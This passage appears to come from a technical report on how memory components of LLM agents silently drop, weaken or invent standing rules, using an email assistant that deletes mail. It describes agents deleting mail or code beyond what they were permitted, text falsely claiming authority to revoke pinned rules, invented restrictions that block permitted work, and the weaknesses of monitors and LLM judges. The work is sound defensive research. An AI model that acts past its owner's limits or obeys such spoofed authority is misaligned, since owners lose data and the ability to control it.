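These results come from one guard and a small set of texts, and better embeddings may help. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models told them apart fairly well. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) also reports large improvements after further training on examples of negation. But replacing the guard's embedding model did not help on new texts. A version that also took shared words into account reached 75 percent balanced accuracy on one test set but only 53 percent on a separately written one, where guessing would give 50.

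Other scores measure an agent's behaviour. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines 12 measures in four groups:

ASI = 0.30 × consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries

Each group's score is the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. The measures include the similarity of answers to equivalent requests, the order of tool calls, agreement between agents, and how often a person has to intervene. Drift is flagged when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

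Averaging makes the index insensitive to a single lost rule. If one measure falls from 1 to 0 and the others stay at 1, the index falls no lower than 0.90. Even if all three measures of tool use fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, which would not trigger an alarm. If an assistant stopped asking before it deleted mail, only one or two measures might change, and only slightly.

Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows, so the results do not show how well it detects drift in real agents. The index could still give developers a broad warning that an agent is behaving differently, and they could then repeat the fixed requests.

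### Change logs and replay

Tracing a change requires saved versions of the memory and a log of edits to it. For each edit, the log should contain the old and new text, the component and model that made it, and what that component had read. If the owner authorized the edit, the log should link to the owner's message.

AgingBench's case of the user loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence also shows why intermediate versions matter. When gpt-4o-mini managed its own notes on the same history, it had recorded VelvetEssence as a preferred store by session 8. From session 12, it gave a neighbour's favourite cosmetics brand when asked for the user's, although the note about VelvetEssence was still there. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes, including that one, and left 5. A developer who saw only the final memory would blame this deletion for the wrong answers, even though they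 had started at session 12.

Saved versions also make the search faster. If the assistant asked before deleting at version 0 but not at version 100, the developer can test version 50 and then repeat the process on the half in which the behaviour changed. Seven tests are enough to find the edit that removed the rule about asking. This works if later edits don't restore the rule. If the rule disappears and returns several times, the search will find one of the changes, but perhaps not the one that caused the harm.

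The developer can then replay the session from just before the edit. Zhu and colleagues store the output of every model call, so they can repeat a run exactly. An exact repeat shows what happened, but to find the cause, the developer has to change something, such as switching off the pruner. After that change, the stored outputs may no longer apply, and the model has to produce new ones, which can vary. The developer needs many replays both with and without the pruner to account for this variation. If the rule disappears in 18 of 20 replays with the pruner and in 1 of 20 without it, the pruner is very probably part of the cause.

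Replay has practical limits. The provider may have since withdrawn the model the agent used. Some summaries, such as the encrypted ones that OpenAI's compaction returns, are unreadable, so a developer can only test how the assistant behaves with them.

### Authorized changes and unreliable judges

Any method that detects change will also detect changes the owner wanted. If the owner writes "you can delete newsletters without asking from now on", the assistant should start failing the old newsletter test. The developer then has to update the expected response and record the owner's message as the reason. Rath's index has the same problem because it compares an agent with its first 20 interactions, so a new instruction from the owner could look like drift for months.

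False alarms can outnumber real ones because most edits are harmless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edits damage a rule. A detector that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 harmless edits will raise about 59 alarms, of which only about 15 percent will be real. Checking only edits that touch a standing rule would reduce the number of false alarms, but a developer first has to know which entries contain rules.

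Developers often use another language model to judge whether a rule has survived an edit. In *Governance Decay*, which used three such judges, any two agreed in only 62 to 83 percent of cases. Even high agreement can be misleading, since one judge marked every rule as lost and still matched the majority verdict in 63 of 81 cases (78 percent).

Judges can also mishandle negation. *NegT2IBench* (2026) gave models a positive and a negated form of each statement when testing whether they could check an image against a description. A judge's answer should change between the two forms every time, but Qwen3-VL-32B's changed in 77.5 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's in 40.7 percent. Judging images differs from judging an agent's notes, but the same check would work on notes. A developer could ask whether the memory requires approval for deletions, then whether it allows deletions without approval,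 and discard the verdict if the answers conflict.

An ordinary program is more reliable when the rule concerns a visible action. For example, it can search the assistant's tool log for deletions that the owner did not approve. It cannot decide whether an email was important, so a person or a model still has to judge rules about "important" mail. The developer can at least test a model judge on examples that people have labelled, including some in which only one word has changed.

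## How can an agent be designed so that its components do not shift its values?

Designers can keep standing rules outside the text that the components rewrite, let only the owner change those rules, and have ordinary code block actions that need approval. Restoring a rule word for word after each compaction has the best evidence, having cut violations from 30 percent to zero in the main test. The other remedies rest on smaller tests, tests of something other than rules, or argument alone. Each remedy also adds a component that can interact with the others.

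### Keeping the rule word for word

Pinning means storing a standing rule word for word in a buffer that the summarizer cannot edit, then putting it back into the context after every compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen's harness did this and also checked that the compacted context still implied the rule. With pinning, the seven models broke no rules in 189 episodes. The larger run on five models also had no violations (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 1.4 percent).

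The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history. A hundred such rules would take up about the same share of a million-token window. A long list might distract the model, but it committed no violations in 60 episodes with 15 irrelevant rules pinned beside the relevant one.

Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. When Chen tested permitted requests, three models completed 99 percent of them with pinning (about 1 refusal in 84 episodes) and 90 percent when the rule was in an uncompressed history (about 8 refusals in 84).

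Putting the rule in the system prompt worked equally well, but an owner's remark in chat reaches the system prompt only if the harness copies it there. A prompt that marked outside material as untrusted did not help, because marking material cannot restore a deleted rule. The violation rate was 43 percent with this prompt and 40 percent with no defence.

Pinning works only for rules that the harness can quote. If the email assistant's owner never deletes letters from her mother but has never said so, the harness has nothing to pin. The harness also has to recognize which statements are rules. Chen's company policies were clearly worded, but people say things like "oh, and check with me first" in the middle of a message about something else. The harness can also pin an instruction that was meant to be temporary, such as "don't delete anything today", and the assistant may still follow it a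 year later.

A model can also break a pinned rule when newer text claims the authority to withdraw it. In one test, such text raised violations from 0 to 17 percent, and labelling the rule as impossible to override lowered them only to 10 percent. The rule, the label and the claim all reach the model as text, so it cannot reliably identify who wrote them.

### Rebuilding from the raw record

Pinning protects the rules, but facts and preferences still pass through summaries and lessons. A designer can keep the raw record, rarely condense it into summaries and lessons, and rebuild them from the record when something goes wrong. In the puzzle experiments, GPT-5.4 did better with raw examples than with consolidated lessons, which supports this approach.

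Rebuilding each summary from the raw record, instead of from the last summary, also stops losses from compounding. If each summary kept a rule 90 percent of the time, the rule would have a 90 percent chance of being in the tenth summary, instead of 35 percent. This estimate is optimistic because summarizers lose more when they read longer histories. The record also eventually outgrows the context window.

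Lam and colleagues build a whole framework around this idea, called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM, March 2026). It has an active memory that the agent can change and a log that it can only add to. A gate checks each proposed change to the active memory and rejects it if

ΔM ∧ M_core ⊨ ⊥

Here ΔM is the proposed update, M_core is a set of protected facts, and ⊨ ⊥ means that the two together lead to a contradiction. The system also periodically corrects the active memory against the log.

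Suppose "ask before deleting anything" is in the protected set. The gate should reject the invented rule "newsletters need no confirmation" because it contradicts the original. But it would accept "the owner trusts the assistant's choices" and "the owner likes to hear about important deletions", because both can be true alongside the original rule. A model might still treat either one as a reason to delete something without asking. The gate would also accept a summary that omits the rule, because leaving a rule out doesn't contradict it.

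SSGM has a second gate for reading, which could hide the rule. This gate withholds entries whose relevance has faded, using the same formula as the pruner, and its formal definition makes no exception for protected facts. A rule could therefore block bad updates to the memory and still be missing from what the model reads when it selects what to delete.

Lam and colleagues prove a limit on drift under certain assumptions. If each rewrite adds at most ε of error, T rewrites can add up to T × ε, but rebuilding after every N rewrites limits the total to about N × ε. With ε at 0.001, a thousand rewrites could add up to 1.0 of error, and rebuilding after every 20 would cap it at about 0.02. The proof assumes that each rebuild leaves only a small error, which is hard to ensure if a language model does the rebuilding. It also measures error by the distance between embeddings, which can be tiny even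 when a rule's meaning is reversed.

SSGM is untested. The paper offers a design and three hypotheses for others to test, one of which is that strict checks will slow writing to memory. Running the checks in the background would avoid the delay, but the agent could then act on a bad update before they finished.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

*Slipstream* reports experiments on another kind of check. When the history gets too long, the agent keeps working from the original context while the summarizer runs. A judge model then compares the summary with the steps the agent took in the meantime. It checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and whether it supports the same plan. If not, the system repairs the summary before the agent uses it.

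In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. The summary replaced this limit with an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent did so and broke the code. An agent still reading the original context would have left the second file alone, and the judge could have noticed the difference.

In tests with Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B on coding and web research, Slipstream beat ordinary compaction in all 12 comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. It also took 11 to 40 percent less time, because the agent did not have to wait for the summary. In the coding test with Qwen, running the summarizer in parallel without a judge saved time but barely changed accuracy, so the accuracy gain came from the judge's check. Judges with only 2 or 3 billion parameters still produced most of that gain.

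These tests measured task success, and the method is less suited to preserving standing rules. The agent took an average of 2.1 further steps in web research and 3.7 in coding, and the judge read only those steps and the summary. If one in 50 of the email assistant's steps is a deletion, a window of four steps contains a deletion only 8 percent of the time, and the judge could approve a summary that left out the deletion rule the other 92 percent of the time. A designer could also show the judge the pinned rules, but inserting them directly is simpler.

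### Separate stores for rules, facts and lessons

The components do much of their damage because they treat every stored sentence alike. For the email assistant, a designer could instead give each kind of text its own store:

| Store | Who writes to it | When an entry goes | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The owner, through the harness | When the owner withdraws it | Always |
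| Facts | The agent, naming a source | When a newer fact replaces it | By search |
| Lessons | The reflector, listing the episodes | When later episodes contradict it | By search, marked as a guess |
| Raw record | The harness, which only adds | When the owner's retention period ends | Only for checks and rebuilding |

One example of a typed entry is Zahn and Chana's Knowledge Object, a format that preserved all 20 project decisions in their compaction test. Each entry has a subject, a predicate, an object and a source. For example, an entry might record "caching technology, vetoed, Redis" and list a team meeting on a certain date as the source. To find an entry, the program computes a key from the subject and predicate and looks up exactly that key.

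Exact keys help when entries look alike. When facts differed in little more than a number, embedding search ranked the right one first only 20 percent of the time, and adding key matching raised this to 100 percent. Lookups cost about $0.002 per question, compared with $0.57 for putting 7,000 facts into Claude Sonnet 4.5's context. But 20 percent of lookups failed when the question used unusual wording, and an owner who says "clear out" instead of "delete" could cause the same kind of failure. Giving the model every active rule each time is therefore safer, and it is affordable because an owner has far fewer rules than facts.

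A separate store protects the rules only if the other components cannot write to it. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, a framework in which the owner defines the rules in versioned, cryptographically signed files. If a summarizer changed a word, the signature would no longer match. But a signature does not show that the rule is sensible or that the harness put the right sentence in the file.

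The harness also has to sort the entries into rules and preferences. "The owner doesn't want to hear about newsletters" could express a preference about notifications or give permission to delete the newsletters. If the harness files a guess as a rule, the guess gets protection it shouldn't have, and if it files a rule as a preference, the pruner can delete the rule. When an entry is ambiguous, the harness should ask the owner once at the start so that it doesn't have to ask at every deletion.

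### When two rules disagree

Telephone engineers developed general ways to settle conflicts between features. In Distributed Feature Composition, which Jackson and Zave proposed in 1998, a call passes through a chain of features. An inactive feature passes signals on unchanged, while an active one can intercept a signal before the next feature receives it, so the order of the features determines which has priority. In an email assistant, the approval check should come directly before the delete tool so that no other component can undo its decision. Someone still has to choose the order, as with the WordPress plugins that Kästner and colleagues describe.

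*Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions* (Bocovich and Atlee, 2014) describes a way to settle conflicts separately for each quantity that features control. If a car's cruise control requests 100 km/h and its speed limiter requests 80, a policy of choosing the lowest requested speed sets the car to 80. Designers need only one policy for speed, however many features control it, instead of a policy for every pair of features.

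An agent's permissions can work similarly. For each proposed action, every applicable rule returns "allow", "ask" or "forbid", and the harness takes the strictest answer:

decision = strictest(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

The owner's rule returns "ask" for a newsletter and the reflector's invented rule returns "allow". The assistant asks because the strictest result applies, regardless of the order of the rules or how many permissive lessons there are. But if the owner's rule is missing, the strictest remaining result may be "allow", so actions that are hard to undo need "ask" as the default.

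This policy can also block useful work. If the owner writes "you can delete newsletters without asking from now on", the old rule still returns "ask", so the new permission never takes effect. The harness has to amend the old rule instead of adding a second one. The reflector might also invent a restriction after one complaint, such as "never touch mail from the accountant", and the assistant would stop filing receipts. Even if each of 20 rules wrongly blocks only 2 percent of permitted actions, together they block 33 percent if their errors are independent.

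Sometimes neither option is stricter than the other. Suppose an employer must delete job applications after six months, and the assistant must ask its owner before deleting anything. If the owner is on vacation when the six months end, the assistant will break a rule whether it waits or deletes. The owner has to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

### What each component assumes and guarantees

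A contract, in software engineering, states what a component assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output. In the original email assistant, the acting model needs the rules in its context, but no component guarantees that they are there. A designer could write these contracts instead:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | The harness keeps the rules elsewhere | The summary lists all unfinished tasks |
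| Pruner | Every entry has the correct type | It deletes no rules |
| Reflector | Its input includes the rules in force at the time | Each lesson names its episodes and grants no permission |
| Retriever | The rule store is complete | The model receives every active rule |
| Delete tool | The owner's app records approvals | It deletes only what the owner approved |

Writing the contracts down also reveals a gap, because no component guarantees that the rule store is complete.

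Contracts for a whole agent have to leave it some freedom. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract accepts any of a class of good outcomes, including a justified refusal or a handoff to a person. *MAS-Lab* (2026) has separate contracts for tools, approvals, delegation and the freshness of context, with checks before, during and after a run.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adds a mathematical bound on drift. His contracts contain hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break if it recovers within a set number of steps. A drift score D, between 0 and 1, combines the share of broken rules with changes in the mix of actions the agent takes. The model for how D changes is

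dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate of drift without correction, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. The correction grows with D until it balances the drift, so the average settles at

D* = α / γ

If α is 0.02 per turn and γ is 0.2, average drift settles at 0.1, and doubling γ halves it. Noise can still push drift above this average for a while.

The result assumes that α, γ and σ stay constant and that correction is proportional to drift. A compaction that removes a rule in one step does not fit these assumptions well. The paper's main condition, that γ must be greater than α, guarantees only that average drift stays below 1, and drift (D) cannot exceed 1 by definition. The bound becomes useful only when γ is many times larger than α.

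Losing one rule might also barely change the score. The contract in the experiments had 12 rules that the program could check. If they count equally and compliance has its default weight of 0.6, breaking one adds only 0.05 to D.

The experiments do not confirm the bound. Bhardwaj reports that drift stayed below 0.27 in sessions of 12 turns, but did not score drift for agents without contracts, so there is no baseline. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then doubled to 0.169 by the twelfth, so it does not appear to have settled. In a separate test, switching off recovery should have increased drift, because recovery is supposed to supply γ, but average drift was unchanged to three decimal places in all four models.

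The contracts helped somewhat with hard rules. Mistral Large 3's compliance rose from 83.8 to 88.2 percent, while most of the other models complied almost perfectly with or without them. Checking took less than 10 milliseconds per action.

A chain of agents can also be less reliable than any one agent in it. If five agents each keep their contract 95 percent of the time and each of the four handoffs works 98 percent of the time, the whole chain works about 71 percent of the time, assuming failures are independent. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks, each handed from one agent to another. When both agents ran on mistral-small-24b, both failed in 90 percent of the tasks where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap, but choosing one from a different vendor made no further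 significant difference.

Overlapping failures matter most for checkers. Suppose a summarizer and its checker each fail on 10 percent of summaries. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 percent. With a 90 percent overlap, both fail on about 9.5 percent, so the checker catches almost none of the summarizer's failures. The experiment tested handoffs, not reviews of summaries, but its result is still a good reason to use a different model as the checker, or an ordinary program where one will do.

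### Approval outside the model

*Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that a designer cannot assume anything about how an unpredictable agent will behave, so something the agent cannot reach has to check its results. For deletions, the check has to come before the agent acts.

In the email assistant, the model would propose a list of forty messages to delete. The harness would show the list in the owner's app and record which messages the owner approved. The delete tool would accept only those, even if the model believed it had permission to delete others. An approval check like this could have protected Summer Yue's inbox whether or not compaction removed her instruction, as long as it covered every command that could delete mail.

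ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), also handles duties that come after an action. If the agent must send a confirmation after each refund, the duty stays open until the agent sends it, and counts as failed if the session ends first. The email assistant could have a similar duty to report each completed deletion.

A gate cannot determine whether a message is important, and Bhardwaj's checker needs another program to supply values such as a score for tone. A gate may also fail to block indirect routes to the same result, such as marking mail as spam when the provider deletes spam after 30 days. The main drawback is the demand on the owner's attention, since someone who has to approve forty lists a week will probably stop reading them.

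### Changing a rule and undoing a change

A design that protects rules better will also preserve outdated rules for longer. Suppose the owner tells the assistant to check with Maria before paying invoices, and Maria later leaves the company. Pinning will still restore the instruction after every compaction. A filter that judges only the content of a change cannot reliably distinguish the owner's correction from drift.

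The harness can instead check where a change came from. When the owner writes "you can delete newsletters without asking from now on", the harness shows the old rule beside the proposed one, and the owner confirms the change with a button that the model cannot press. An email claiming that the rule has changed therefore has no effect on the rule unless the owner confirms the change. Chen considers a trusted channel of this kind the central open problem for pinning, because authority expressed only in text can always be imitated.

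Confirming every change would be tedious, so the harness could apply new restrictions immediately and require confirmation only for new permissions. A mistaken restriction usually wastes time, while a mistaken permission may lead to lost mail. Restrictions would then pile up, so the owner should occasionally get a list of the rules and when each last affected an action. A rule that has had no effect for a year may be obsolete, or the rare event it was meant for may not have happened yet. The harness should ask the owner about such a rule, because letting it expire silently would repeat the pruner's mistake.

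*Agentic Behavior Engineering* keeps limits that change often in a separate file that has its own version number and that the contracts refer to. An owner can then raise a spending limit without editing the rest of the contract, and anyone investigating a purchase can see which limit applied that day.

Saved versions also allow rollback, but restoring only the rules may not restore the behaviour if later memories remain, as in Tallam's experiment. The harness should therefore restore the last good version of every store, including the lessons and facts, then reapply the changes the owner has authorized since and rebuild the lessons from the raw record. It should then repeat the test requests before the agent resumes work.

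After restoring an old version, the harness should reapply the owner's later changes, or it would bring back rules that the owner had withdrawn. Rollback also cannot recover a deleted email or recall a sent one. To make deletions reversible, the delete tool could move messages to a folder that keeps them for a month, though this would use some storage and reduce privacy somewhat.

### The email assistant, rebuilt

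On the first day, the owner makes the same request to the rebuilt assistant. The harness proposes "ask before deleting anything" as a standing rule, and the owner confirms it. The assistant finds forty newsletters, the owner approves the list, and the delete tool removes exactly those messages. When the history grows too long, the summarizer shortens it and the harness adds the rule back to the shortened history.

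The reflector then stores a lesson: "The owner approved deleting forty old newsletters after seeing the list." The lesson identifies the event it came from and cannot grant permission. Two months later, the owner asks the assistant to clear out everything from last year's conference. The retriever finds the notes about the conference, and the harness adds the rule automatically, without a search. The assistant proposes a list of messages to delete and waits for approval. If it tried to delete them without waiting, the tool would block the deletion.

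This design deals with much of each form of drift, but not all of it:

| Form of drift | What the design prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rule | Compaction or pruning removes the rule | The harness never recognized the sentence as a rule |
| Weakened or strengthened rule | A component rewrites the owner's words | The model interprets "deleting" too narrowly or too broadly |
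| Invented rule | A lesson grants permission | A lesson affects which emails the assistant proposes to delete |
| Misplaced preference | The preference loses its source | The assistant rushes through tax documents without breaking any rule |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix, because the assistant has permission to read tax documents and a gate can't easily check whether it read them carefully enough. The owner could add a rule about tax documents, but would have to think of the problem first.

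Pinning and the approval gate can also fail together, because both depend on the harness having recognized the rule. If the harness misses 5 rules in 100, the pinned list and the gate will lack the same 5. A default of asking before deleting anything closes this gap for deletions, but a designer is unlikely to have chosen a default that covers a rule such as "never reply to my landlord before noon".

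Finally, the owner is part of the system. If the first thirty lists contain only newsletters, the owner may approve the thirty-first without opening it, even if it includes a contract. The harness will then record a valid approval, and the tool will delete the contract. The harness could make this less likely by putting unusual messages at the top of the list, but a component would have to decide which messages are unusual.
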